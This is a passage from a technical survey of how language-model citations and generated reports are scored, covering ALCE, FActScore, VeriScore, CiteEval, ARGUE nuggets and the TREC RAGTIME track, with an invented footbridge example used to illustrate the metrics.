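The cited pages probably appear in training data less often than the Wikipedia articles that cite them. Of the 87 million web addresses cited in MegaWika 2, only 1.4 million also appear in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages for pretraining. Other training collections are broader and may contain many more of them. But if a model was trained on the Wikipedia sentence and not its source, it can easily reduce the loss by recalling the sentence. It can then learn to write "1931" from memory and add a citation marker without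 learning to use the newsletter. SelfCite's reward has a related weakness. If a model can already recall the date, removing the newsletter hardly makes the date less likely, so the reward for citing the newsletter shrinks.

Articles that were in a model's training data also make test results hard to interpret, because the model can reproduce the right facts without using the sources. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by building their dataset from 1,320 recent events, most of which happened after the tested models' training data ended. They left out subjects such as celebrities, whose histories would already be in that data.

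Their results also show that common measures can't reveal whether a model used its sources. GPT-3.5's articles scored higher for fluency when it had no documents than when it had five passages (4.62 against 4.29 out of 5). The articles written without documents also overlapped in wording with the real Wikipedia articles almost as much as those written with passages (16.2 against 17.4 out of 100).

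Choosing recent events works only for a while. Later models have been trained on events that were new to the models of early 2024, and most likely on the May 2024 articles in MegaWika 2 as well. The corpus records when each article was created, so a user can select articles newer than a given model if the corpus has been updated since. Barham and colleagues have downloaded later Wikipedia dumps for this purpose, but had processed only those from May 2024 when they described the corpus.

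A researcher can also test directly whether a model relies on a source by changing the source. If the researcher changes the footbridge's opening year from 1931 to 1934 in the newsletter given to the model, a model that uses the newsletter should write 1934. If it still writes 1931 and cites the newsletter, it is using what it learned in training instead of the source.

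## How is support for a single claim scored?

Most citation scores start from a yes-or-no judgment about whether a source supports a claim. Evaluators must also decide how to score a sentence that has several citations or is only partly supported, and how much of each source to check. These decisions can greatly change the score. In the example below, the same four sentences score 50% under one rule and 0% under another.

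### Citation recall and precision

Many researchers use the formulas of ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For each of its 3,000 questions, a system searches a collection of 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages per sentence. An entailment model then checks the citations. Let *s* be a sentence, *C* the passages it cites, and φ(text, *s*) the model's output, which is 1 if the text entails the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The recall of a sentence is

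recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The model reads all the cited passages joined together, so two passages can support a sentence jointly. The precision of one citation *c* is

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and either φ(c, s) = 1 or φ(C without c, s) = 0; otherwise 0

A citation counts if its sentence has full support and the citation either supports the sentence alone or is needed for that support. An answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations.

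The invented report below has four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Cited documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Lower Marling footbridge opened in 1931. | A gives the year; B is about trout fishing | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| 2. The footbridge had oak planks and cost £400. | C mentions the oak but not the cost | 0 | C: 0 |
| 3. Local farmers paid for the footbridge. | None | 0 | – |
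| 4. The footbridge stayed open for 47 years. | D says it opened in 1931; E says it closed in 1978 | 1 | D: 1, E: 1 |

Sentences 1 and 4 have full support, so recall is 2/4. A passes because it supports sentence 1 on its own. B fails because it doesn't support sentence 1 on its own, and the sentence is still supported without it. Neither D nor E supports sentence 4 alone, but both pass because removing either one breaks the support. C fails because its sentence lacks full support. Without the full-support requirement, C would pass, since removing it leaves nothing that supports the sentence. Three of the five citations pass, so precision is 3/5. Papers such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combine recall and precision into a citation F1, which here is about 0.55.

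Gao and colleagues did not require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may welcome them. But an extra source scores 1 only if it supports the whole sentence on its own. Suppose the writer adds to sentence 4 a second page, F, saying that the bridge closed in 1978. Neither E nor F supports the whole sentence, and because both give the date, either could be removed without losing support. Both therefore score 0, and the sentence's precision falls from 2/2 to 1/3.

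Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly penalizes partial support. They describe an alternative that Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used with human annotators. If the citations together support the sentence but none does so alone, every citation that supports part of it counts. D, E and F would all pass under this rule. The rule requires a judge that can recognize partial support, and when Gao and colleagues tried ChatGPT for this in 2023, the results were poor. Their human annotators also gave credit for partial support, and agreed with the automatic metric on only 66% of the citations it marked irrelevant.

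An answer can score well on citations without being useful. On one of ALCE's datasets, copying the top search result and citing it gives a citation recall and precision of 99.4%. Copying only its first two sentences gives 98.7%, but that answer contains 18.9% of the expected answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

A stricter rule requires every cited document to support the whole sentence alone. None of the four sentences passes. B is irrelevant to sentence 1, C supports only half of sentence 2, sentence 3 has no citation, and neither D nor E alone supports sentence 4. RAGTIME, an evaluation of generated reports, uses a rule of this kind. The rule helps readers because they can open any one of the citations and find the whole claim there. But it fails sentence 4, which correctly combines two sources. A writer could satisfy the rule by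 giving the two dates in separate sentences and letting the reader do the subtraction.

### Splitting sentences into claims

Sentence 2 gets no credit under either rule, although its source supports the claim about oak planks. An evaluator can instead split the sentence into "The footbridge had oak planks" and "The footbridge cost £400" and check each claim separately. The report then has five claims, three of which are supported, so its recall rises from 50% to 60%.

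*FActScore* (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, made this method popular for checking long texts. A language model splits a text *y* into a set *A* of atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then compares each fact with a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the knowledge source supports) / (number of facts in A)

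A model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count. A model that writes only a few safe facts can score higher than one that writes many useful ones. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact is equally important, and that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself.

Because every fact has equal weight, the score depends on how the splitter divides a sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A good split produces four claims: Babbage was French, he was a mathematician, he was a philosopher, and he was a food critic. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the sentence scores 50%, and the split shows which two claims are false.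 A coarser split produces "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic". Both are false, so the same sentence scores 0%.

Splitting can also remove details that a sentence's meaning depends on. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The splitter RefChecker turns this into several short statements, one of which says that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the date or the exclusion. A source that includes the overseas departments will give a larger number and seem to contradict that statement, even though the original sentence was correct.

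VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer introduced in 2024, avoids this by keeping such details attached, so it would keep the sentence about France as a single claim. It extracts only claims that a source could verify, which excludes opinions, for example. It also sets a target number of claims, *K*, so that a short, safe answer doesn't automatically score well. If *K* is 20 and eight of an answer's ten claims are supported, the answer's precision is 8/10 but its recall is 8/20.

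Because VeriScore's claims are longer, one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the whole claim fail. TriQua is designed to keep the advantages of both methods. It stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a core fact with the date and the exclusion attached as qualifiers, checks the fact and qualifiers together, and then gives credit for each part separately.

### How much the splitter changes the score

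Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models, and scored the resulting claims with FActScore's checker. The splitters below are all prompts for a language model except PredPatt, which extracts claims from a grammatical analysis of the sentence. A language model then turns those claims into fluent English.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Share supported |
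|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% |

The range from 24.1% to 35.3% is mostly due to PredPatt. The prompts differ greatly in how finely they split text into claims, but their average scores are within 2.3 percentage points of each other. PredPatt's problem is that 14% of its claims don't follow from the sentences they came from. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia biography is unlikely to confirm.

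A bad splitter can change which model looks best. GPT-4's biographies score highest with every prompt, but they rank third with PredPatt, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support before checking it against the source. This is sensible, because otherwise the writer is blamed for errors the splitter introduced. But discarding these claims raised PredPatt's average only to 27.6%, while the prompts scored between 35.6% and 38.0%. They also prefer splitters that produce more claims supported by the original sentence. Such splitters locate errors more precisely, but a higher count can also come from trivial claims. A sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List* can yield the claim "Schindler's List is a film", which counts as much as the claim that Neeson starred in it.

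Restoring lost context changes scores much more than switching between prompts. A splitter may turn "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema" into "He was a director", and a checker that sees only this claim can't identify "he". In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) had a language model add the missing names and details to the claims that had scored 33.0%. With the same biographies and the same number of claims, the score rose to 46.0%.

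A correct claim can fail if the context added to it is wrong. When "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the checker also has to judge the decade and the influence. DnDScore therefore gives the checker both versions, the short claim to verify and the longer one to explain it. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze obtained scores from 33.0% to 61.5% for the same texts, depending on how they split the sentences, added context and checked the claims. The highest score may be due to rewriting sentences before splitting them, which repeats easy facts such as the subject's nationality. But after a filter removed redundant and uninformative claims, the score was still 59.2%. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and two FActScores are comparable only if the whole procedure is the same.

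Splitters now make few outright mistakes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two authors checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Half of these were slight changes of meaning, and correcting the problems changed the average score over all 120 passages by only 0.006. The larger disagreements come from defensible choices, such as how finely to split and how much context to keep.

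Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared three of these choices with human labels for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest model they used for most of their tests, the average error was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. These differences are small, and the human score was a share of atomic facts, which favors methods that count small units.

Splitting may not help when a checker only needs a verdict on one short claim. On a set of claims with the evidence supplied, the same model reached an F1 of 86.2% without splitting, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. Liu and colleagues explain that the whole claim fails if the checker rejects any part of it, so small errors add up. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly reject about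 19% of supported four-part claims. Splitting is most useful for giving partial credit and for showing an editor which part of a sentence to fix.

Evaluators who split a sentence into claims also have to decide which citations belong to each claim. *ALiiCE* (2024) assigns citations by position, so a citation in the middle of a sentence applies to the claim before it. In one of its examples, a sentence makes two claims, and one passage supports both while another supports only the second. ALCE's formula counts the second passage as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for the claim it follows. The report-writing system *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient because it checks every claim in a paragraph against all the sources the paragraph cites, so a claim can pass even if its own citation is wrong.

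### Graded support and CiteEval

Evaluators can also give credit for partial support by keeping each sentence whole and using more than two grades. If partial support earns half a point, the four sentences about the footbridge score 2.5/4. Some evaluators use a different set of three labels, which distinguishes a source that contradicts a claim from one that has too little information to settle it. This helps editors because a contradicted claim is probably wrong, while a claim with too little evidence may only need a better source.

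*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5. For a sentence *s* with citations *C*, ALCE's recall depends only on φ(*C*, *s*), while CiteEval's rating also depends on everything the system retrieved, the user's question and the rest of the answer. For example, a sentence about inertia that cites a supporting passage from a science-fiction film script gets full marks in ALCE, but CiteEval lowers its rating if the system had also retrieved a physics textbook. A citation that supports half a sentence scores 0 in ALCE but gets some credit in CiteEval, especially if nothing better was available.

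The rater first decides where each sentence came from, and skips those that only repeat the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, as well as those that come from the model's own knowledge. For every other sentence, the rater lists the changes that would improve its citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding missing evidence, and then rates the original citations in light of these changes.

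In the footbridge report, a rater would delete B from sentence 1 and leave sentence 4 as it is. Sentence 2 would get a middling rating, and the rater would search the other retrieved pages for the cost. If one of those pages said that local farmers had paid for the bridge, sentence 3 would get the lowest rating because it doesn't cite that page.

Three annotators rated each of 1,200 answers in this way, and their ratings agreed well (0.77 out of 1). They gave 62% of the sentences a 5 and 10% a 1. The remaining 28% fell in between, a distinction that a yes-or-no label would have hidden.

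Xu and colleagues then automated the procedure with GPT-4o. The table shows the Pearson correlation between several metrics and the human ratings of single sentences.

| Metric | Model that checks support | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE-style recall | T5-XXL | 0.41 |
| LongCite's recall, which allows partial support | GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.73 |

The comparison with LongCite's metric is fairer than the one with ALCE's, because CiteEval and LongCite's metric both use GPT-4o. But the human raters followed CiteEval's own guidelines, which accounts for some of its advantage. The correlations also depend heavily on uncited sentences. When Xu and colleagues left these out, CiteEval's correlation fell to 0.47 and LongCite's to 0.33. Noticing a missing citation seems to be much easier than grading an existing one as a person would.

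How a metric treats uncited sentences also affects how models compare. The LongCite models scored higher than GPT-4o on their developers' own benchmark. CiteEval gives LongCite-9B 0.56 out of 1 and GPT-4o 0.90 when uncited sentences that need a source lower the score, and 0.84 and 0.95 when they don't. According to Xu and colleagues, one possible reason for the reversal is that LongCite's metric gives full marks to every sentence that needs no citation, which favors long answers with many such sentences.

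CiteEval's rating mixes support with other qualities. A 3 can mean that evidence is missing, that there are too many citations, or that a more credible source was available. The list of changes shows which of these applies, so it is often more useful than the rating. CiteEval also requires everything the system retrieved, but commercial search engines usually show users only the sources they cite, so outsiders can't apply the full method to them.

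### Checking a span instead of a page

All these scores depend on how much of the source the checker reads. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages instead of whole web pages because people can check them more easily and more of them fit into a model's input. Some systems cite individual sentences or give character offsets into the source. For example, a citation might point to characters 1,200 to 1,249 of the parish newsletter, which contain "Our footbridge, opened in 1931, needs new planks." These offsets give the position of the evidence in the source, unlike those in MegaWika 2.

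A claim is much easier to check when its citation points to the exact line in the source, because a reader can go straight there and a program can confirm that any quoted words appear in it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) argue in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that evidence isn't properly visible to a reviewer who can't find the part of the source that matches the claim.

Short evidence is also less likely to exceed the amount of text an entailment model can read. According to ALiiCE, joining several passages can exceed this limit and keep the relevant line from reaching the model. Larger models can have the same problem if a program shortens their input. In one of Ozturk and Aydiner's tests, their software had cut the text containing the correct answer from the model's input in 118 of 221 selected cases. After they repaired the software, the text was present in all 221.

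Checking only a short span is risky because the surrounding text may change its meaning. If the newsletter's next line says that 1931 is only the date on the plaque and that the council minutes show 1932, the span supports the claim even though the page as a whole doesn't. Pronouns cause similar errors. The span "It opened in 1931" seems to support the claim, but "it" may refer to the bridge in the next village. A system that chooses its own spans can also pick only the line that supports its claim.

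As a compromise, Wyvern first checks each claim against a summary of its source and reads the full text only if the summary doesn't seem to support the claim. This saves work and corrects many false alarms, but it can't catch the problem with the plaque. If the summary says that the bridge opened in 1931, the claim passes and the checker never reads the correction. To catch such cases, a checker would also have to read the text around the evidence for claims that pass. A paragraph on each side would be enough for the newsletter, but not for a correction at the end of a long report.

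### The cited source or any source?

ALCE checks a claim only against the passages cited for it. FActScore uses a fixed knowledge source, whether or not the text cites it, and VeriScore searches the web with Google. These methods measure different kinds of support, and *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates medical answers, found that the verification method greatly changes the score. The table shows how their results can differ for the claim that the footbridge opened in 1931.

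| Situation | Check against the cited source | Check against any source found |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true but cites a page about trout fishing | Fails | Passes |
| The cited newsletter has a misprint, and the bridge opened in 1913 | Passes | Fails if the search finds the correct year |
| The claim is true, but only the cited newsletter mentions it, and the search misses it | Passes | Fails |
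| Many websites have copied the newsletter's misprint | Passes | Probably passes |

Checking a claim only against its cited source misses errors in that source. If any source can count as support, the score misses bad citations, and an accurate report with no citations would get a perfect score. This method can also reject accurate claims about obscure subjects. For example, a village footbridge may not appear in Wikipedia, so FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, would count a correct opening date as unsupported. A web search covers more, but its results change over time, which makes old scores hard to reproduce.

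*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports both kinds of score side by side for a set of expert-written questions. The two scores together are more informative than either alone, especially if an editor can see both for each claim. If the cited source doesn't support a claim but another source does, the editor can usually just replace the citation. If the cited source supports the claim but another source contradicts it, the editor has to find out which source is right.

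## How is a whole report scored?

A report can get a perfect support score while containing almost no information. Suppose someone asks for a history of the Lower Marling footbridge, and a system returns the single sentence "The footbridge opened in 1931" with a citation to the parish newsletter. Its citation recall and precision are both 100%, but the reader still doesn't know who built the bridge or when it closed. To score the whole report, an evaluator also needs a list of what the report should include.

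### Nuggets

Evaluators call each item on such a list a nugget. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 2003 question-answering task at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which is run by the US standards agency NIST and lets research teams try their systems on a shared task. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) used a related method in research on summaries. They compared several people's summaries of the same events and weighted each fact by how many summaries included it. In one example, four summaries mentioned the accusation against two Libyans over the Lockerbie bombing and three gave the year of the indictment, so these facts had weights of 4 and 3.

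Mayfield and colleagues write each nugget as a question with a list of acceptable answers, and link each answer to the documents that contain it. For the footbridge, one question might be "When did the footbridge close?", with the answer "1978" linked to the council minutes. The answers need the right level of detail. If "June" is acceptable and a document gives the date as 26 June, the list should also include "26 June", so that a scorer can tell it from a wrong answer such as "12 June".

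A report earns a nugget only if one of its sentences answers the question and cites a document that contains the answer. Nugget recall is the number of nuggets earned divided by the number on the list. If the footbridge request had 16 nuggets, the one-sentence report would have a recall of 1/16, and even with perfect precision its F1 would be only about 0.12. A report that answered all 16 questions without citations would have a recall of zero.

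Some evaluators refine this count. *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can give "vital" nuggets twice the weight of "okay" ones, and can require either all of a question's answers or just one. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) mentions having a language model rate how well a report addresses each nugget, from 0 to 5.

### Eight outcomes for a sentence

Mayfield and colleagues combine nuggets and citations in a framework called ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation). A person or program answers up to eight yes-or-no questions about each sentence. In substance, they are:

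- Does the sentence have a citation?
- Is the cited document relevant to the request?
- Does the document support the sentence?
- Does the sentence answer a nugget question?
- Does the sentence say that some information is missing from the documents?
- Is there a nugget for that missing information?
- Does the sentence need a citation?
- Is this the first time the report makes the claim?

Most sentences need only some of these questions, because each answer determines the next question. The answers lead to one of eight outcomes. In the invented examples below, document A gives the opening date, B is about trout fishing and C mentions the oak planks. The assessor has written nuggets for the opening date, the closing date and the designer, whose name isn't in any of the documents.

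| Outcome | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cited document doesn't support the sentence | "The footbridge opened in 1931 [B]." | Penalty |
| 2. The document supports the sentence, but the sentence answers no nugget question | "The planks were oak [C]." | None |
| 3. The document supports the sentence, which answers a nugget question | "The footbridge opened in 1931 [A]." | Reward |
| 4. The sentence has no citation and needs none | "The footbridge has a long history." | None |
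| 5. The sentence needs a citation, has none and makes a new claim | "Local farmers paid for the footbridge." | Penalty |
| 6. The sentence has no citation but repeats an earlier claim | "As noted, local farmers paid for it." | None |
| 7. The sentence wrongly reports missing information | "The documents don't give a closing date." | Penalty |
| 8. The sentence correctly reports missing information | "The documents don't name the designer." | Reward |

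Outcome 8 is useful because a request may ask for something that the documents don't contain. Without it, a system couldn't improve its score by stating that the information is missing.

Precision is the number of rewarded sentences divided by the total number of rewarded and penalized sentences. Sentences that are neither rewarded nor penalized don't count. These rules are meant as a typical setup, and evaluators can change them.

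### The report on *Avatar* and *Avengers*

Mayfield and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on a request from a Hollywood reporter. The reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the title of highest-grossing film, and what was done to bring audiences back and increase the takings. The assessor wrote five nugget questions:

1. When did *Avatar* first take the title? (2010)
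2. When did *Endgame* take it? (2019)
3. What did the studio do to *Endgame* to get there? (It added footage.)
4. When did *Avatar* retake the title? (2021)
5. What event made that possible? (A re-release in China.)

The generated report has 16 sentences, which fall into four of the eight outcomes.

| Outcome | Sentences | What one of them says |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Supported, answers a nugget question | 5 | The re-release in China returned *Avatar* to the top |
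| 2. Supported, answers none | 2 | *Endgame* passed *Avatar* with $2.787 billion |
| 4. No citation needed | 5 | Both films are among the highest-grossing in history |
| 6. Uncited repeat | 4 | *Avatar* benefited from the delay of new films in the pandemic |

The last three rows contain 11 sentences, and all of them drop out:

precision = 5 / (16 − 11) = 1.0

recall = 3 / 5 = 0.6

The perfect precision is therefore based on five sentences. Three are about the re-release in China, so together they earn only one nugget. The report omits the dates when *Avatar* first took the title and when it took it back, which the reporter had asked for.

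One of the classifications also looks generous. The report's fifth sentence states, without a citation, that one strategy was to re-release *Endgame* with additional content. The assessor gave it outcome 6, but the claim hadn't appeared earlier in the report. The next two sentences give the details and cite sources for them. If the fifth sentence counted as a new claim, it would be penalized, and precision would fall to 5/6, or 0.83. With so few sentences left in the calculation, one debatable judgment can change the score a lot.

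Evaluators have good reasons to leave some sentences out of a precision score. An introduction needs no source, and a supported fact that the assessor didn't ask for may still interest the reader. But the score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many sentences it covers.

### The pilot in 2024

*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large trial of ARGUE. The trial was part of NeuCLIR, a TREC track (a shared task with its own organizers) on searching documents in other languages. Systems received requests in English and wrote English reports from news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. Four teams submitted 51 runs, each containing one system's full set of reports. NIST's assessors judged 20 or 21 requests per language, with about 14 nugget questions each. They wrote their own report before preparing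 these questions.

The best runs scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure, which leaves out neutral sentences, as in the *Avatar* example. But no run answered half of the nugget questions, and at best only about 30% of citations led to a document relevant to the request. The track calls this last figure "citation precision", although it measures relevance and not whether a citation helps support its sentence.

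The assessors looked for nugget answers without knowing whether a sentence had a citation, so that a citation couldn't influence them. A sentence could cite up to two documents. The assessors judged each document separately and didn't check whether the two together supported the sentence.

### RAGTIME's documents and requests

In 2025, the report task became its own track, RAGTIME (RAG TREC Instrument for Multilingual Evaluation). Its collection has just over four million news articles, with 1,000,095 each in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026). The articles come from Common Crawl's news archive for August 2021 to July 2024. The organizers removed very short and very long articles and sampled 915 per language per day, so no language or period dominates the collection.

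A request has a title, a background section about the person asking, a problem statement and a length limit. In one example, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America asks about theories of how and why the Inca built Machu Picchu. Pairs of assessors wrote the requests, and each assessor could read English and one of the other languages. They kept a request only if they found important information in at least two languages and at least ten useful documents overall.

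The assessors wrote 50 problem statements and gave 11 of them a second background, for a total of 61 requests. The same question from an archaeologist and from a tourist might call for different reports, so the second backgrounds test whether systems tailor their reports to the person asking. Each request had two length limits, 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) and 10,000 characters. People assessed only the shorter reports, and only for 34 of the requests. Assessing the longer ones by hand would have cost too much, so the organizers scored them with Auto-ARGUE.

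### Four phases of assessment

To find the facts, the assessors read documents that the submitted reports had cited or that search systems had ranked highly. They graded each document by its value for the report, marked useful passages and translated the important facts into English.

**Writing the nuggets.** An assessor decided which broad questions a good report should answer for this reader, chose the facts that answered them and rewrote those facts as short questions with answers. The facts were already in English, so one person could choose among those from all four languages. For example, NIST's released annotations include a question about which award Geoffrey Hinton received in 2018 for work on neural networks, with the answer "Turing Award".

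The requests had 16 nugget questions on average. In an earlier dry run, the organizers used language models to write the questions from the marked passages, and the average was 146. A 2,000-character report has room for about 125 characters per answer if there are 16 questions, but fewer than 14 if there are 146, so much of the assessor's work in this phase is deciding what to leave out.

**Checking the citations.** For each sentence, the assessors judged whether each cited document supported it fully, partially or not at all. The reports contained 25,032 sentence-document pairs. A model judged 7,961 of them because an error had kept them from reaching the assessors.

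Finally, the assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the nuggets. Only 9,485 sentences (39%) mentioned a nugget. To get credit for the nugget, a sentence also had to pass the citation check.

### Every citation must support the whole sentence

RAGTIME's main precision measure is sentence support, the share of a report's sentences that are supported by their citations. Each cited document must fully support the sentence on its own, so a correct sentence that combines information from two sources fails. Lawrie and colleagues don't count partial support because the judgment doesn't record which part of the sentence is unsupported.

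The rule also makes extra citations risky. If each citation independently has an 80% chance of fully supporting its sentence, a sentence with two citations passes 64% of the time, and a sentence with three passes 51% of the time. The run with the best sentence support had about one citation per sentence. The three runs from Central South University averaged more than three and scored between 0.04 and 0.13, although they may simply have had worse citations.

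Each system sets its own sentence boundaries, which can lead to strange results under this rule. One team, DFKI, submitted each report as a single "sentence" of more than 10,000 characters with about 50 citations. That sentence would pass only if every cited document supported the entire report.

Unlike ARGUE's precision, sentence support gives credit for supported sentences that answer no nugget question. The *Avatar* report has seven sentences with supporting citations and nine with no citation. Its sentence support would be 7/16, or 0.44, if uncited sentences counted as failures, and 7/7 if they were excluded. The published definition doesn't specify how to treat uncited sentences, so a perfect ARGUE precision doesn't guarantee high sentence support.

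### How the systems did

The track received 61 report runs, 47 for the multilingual task and 14 for a version that used only the English articles. The table shows some of the scores for short reports, averaged over the requests. "Nugget coverage" is the track's name for nugget recall.

| Team and run | Task | Nugget coverage | Sentence support |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State University, `las_ag_round_robin` | Multilingual | **0.232** | 0.312 |
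| Track organizers, `extractive_rag` | Multilingual | 0.227 | 0.550 |
| GenAIus, `genaius-cluster` | Multilingual | 0.218 | 0.521 |
| HLTCOE, `cru-ablR-PlaidX-` | Multilingual | 0.178 | **0.643** |
| WueRAG | English | 0.152 | 0.530 |
| Democritus University of Thrace, `duth-mlir-pybm25-report` | English | 0.000 | 0.475 |

No run had both the highest coverage and the highest sentence support. The run with the highest coverage earned fewer than four of 16 nuggets on average, and less than a third of its sentences passed the citation check. The run with the highest sentence support earned about three nuggets. The reports in the last row, which had about six sentences each, resemble the one-sentence report about the footbridge. Their citations passed the check more often than those of the run with the highest coverage, but the reports earned no nuggets.

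The low coverage has several causes. A nugget counts only if the sentence also passes the strict citation rule, so a sentence can give the right answer and get no credit. The length limit was tight, and most runs exceeded it, so the organizers cut off the end of their reports. Auto-ARGUE scored one GenAIus run's coverage at 0.478 for short reports and 0.644 for long ones. Lawrie and colleagues also blame search, because systems can't report information they didn't retrieve.

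Some teams designed their systems around this problem. *Question-Driven Multilingual Retrieval and Report Generation for the RAGTIME Track* (Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi, 2026) describes the system behind GenAIus's runs. It generates a set of questions for the request, then retrieves the same number of documents for each question, which keeps one aspect of the topic from crowding out the rest. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* (Dietz, Li and colleagues) describes Crucible, the system behind the HLTCOE run. Crucible is also based on ideas from nugget evaluation.

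Crucible's team includes three of the track's organizers, and teams from their center at Johns Hopkins submitted 29 of the 61 runs. NIST's assessors, not the organizers, judged the reports, which limits the scope for favoritism. But organizers who helped design the scoring rule know better than other entrants what it rewards.

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems that include reasonable checks. The human scores don't fit this conclusion well, because more than a third of the sentences failed even in the best run. Auto-ARGUE's scores, which exceed 0.9 for several runs, fit it better.

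The published F1 scores for the human judgments also look much too low, probably because the calculation left out the factor of 2 in the formula. The organizers' run has a coverage of 0.227 and a support of 0.550, which have a harmonic mean of 0.32, but its published F1 is 0.145. Averaging F1 over requests can lower it somewhat, but nearly all the runs have an F1 a little under half the harmonic mean of their two scores. Leaving out the factor wouldn't change the order of the runs.

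### Nuggets are opinions

Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as an assessor's opinion of what matters. Researchers who evaluate search engines have long treated document relevance the same way, because people disagree about it too much for it to count as a fact. The person who wrote the request should therefore also judge the reports, even months later.

The NeuCLIR pilot shows how much one assessor can miss. Assessors reading the reports could mark a supported sentence as containing a crucial nugget that should have been on the list. They found an average of 1.6 such nuggets per report in Chinese, 1.9 in Persian and 0.6 in Russian, compared with lists of about 14 nuggets. This is a strong argument for not penalizing supported sentences that match no nugget. But a system can then pad its report with irrelevant, well-cited facts, and only the length limit discourages this.

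A coverage of 0.23 therefore means the report contained, with adequate citations, 23% of what one assessor wanted. Another assessor might have given the same report 0.15 or 0.30. Comparisons between systems are safer because all systems are scored against the same list, but small gaps mean little. The difference between 0.232 and 0.227, for example, is less than a tenth of a nugget per report.

Writing nuggets by hand is slow, and *DoGMaTiQ* points out that an evaluation that depends on handwritten nuggets is only partly automatic. Language models could write them, but Mayfield and colleagues want people to do it, because otherwise a report might score well just for resembling what another model would write. For the 2026 track, Lawrie and colleagues planned a task that measures how closely system-written lists match human ones. Systems list the questions a report should answer, and assessors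 count how many of their own nuggets those questions match.

### A closed and trusted collection

The assessors assume that the documents in the fixed collection are truthful, so they don't have to investigate every news story. But a report gets a penalty if it corrects a false story using knowledge from outside the collection.

News articles often contradict each other even when carefully reported. Two stories about an earthquake may give different death tolls because one appeared a day later. Mayfield and colleagues let the assessor decide whether to accept both tolls as answers to one question. Accepting both would be sensible for a general report on the earthquake, but a report on how the press covered it would need to distinguish between them.

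ARGUE also gives no credit for analysis that goes beyond the documents. Suppose three articles report that a company has closed its Moscow office, sold a factory and stopped advertising in Russia. An analyst might conclude that the company is leaving the country. If none of the articles says so, the conclusion doesn't count as supported, however sound it is. At best, the assessor treats it as a summary of earlier sentences and ignores it. Many readers would find this conclusion the most valuable sentence in the report, but a system tuned to these scores may learn to leave such sentences out. Mayfield and colleagues also leave writing quality to other measures, so a jumble of well-cited facts can score as well as a clear account.

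### Test collections and Wikipedia

Source-linked corpora such as MegaWika 2 can also serve as yardsticks, but they have almost the opposite strengths.

| | RAGTIME 2025 | MegaWika 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the sentences | Report-writing systems | Mostly Wikipedia's editors |
| Stated request and reader | Yes | No |
| List of required content | About 16 nuggets per request | None |
| Human judgments of support | 17,071 sentence–document pairs | None |
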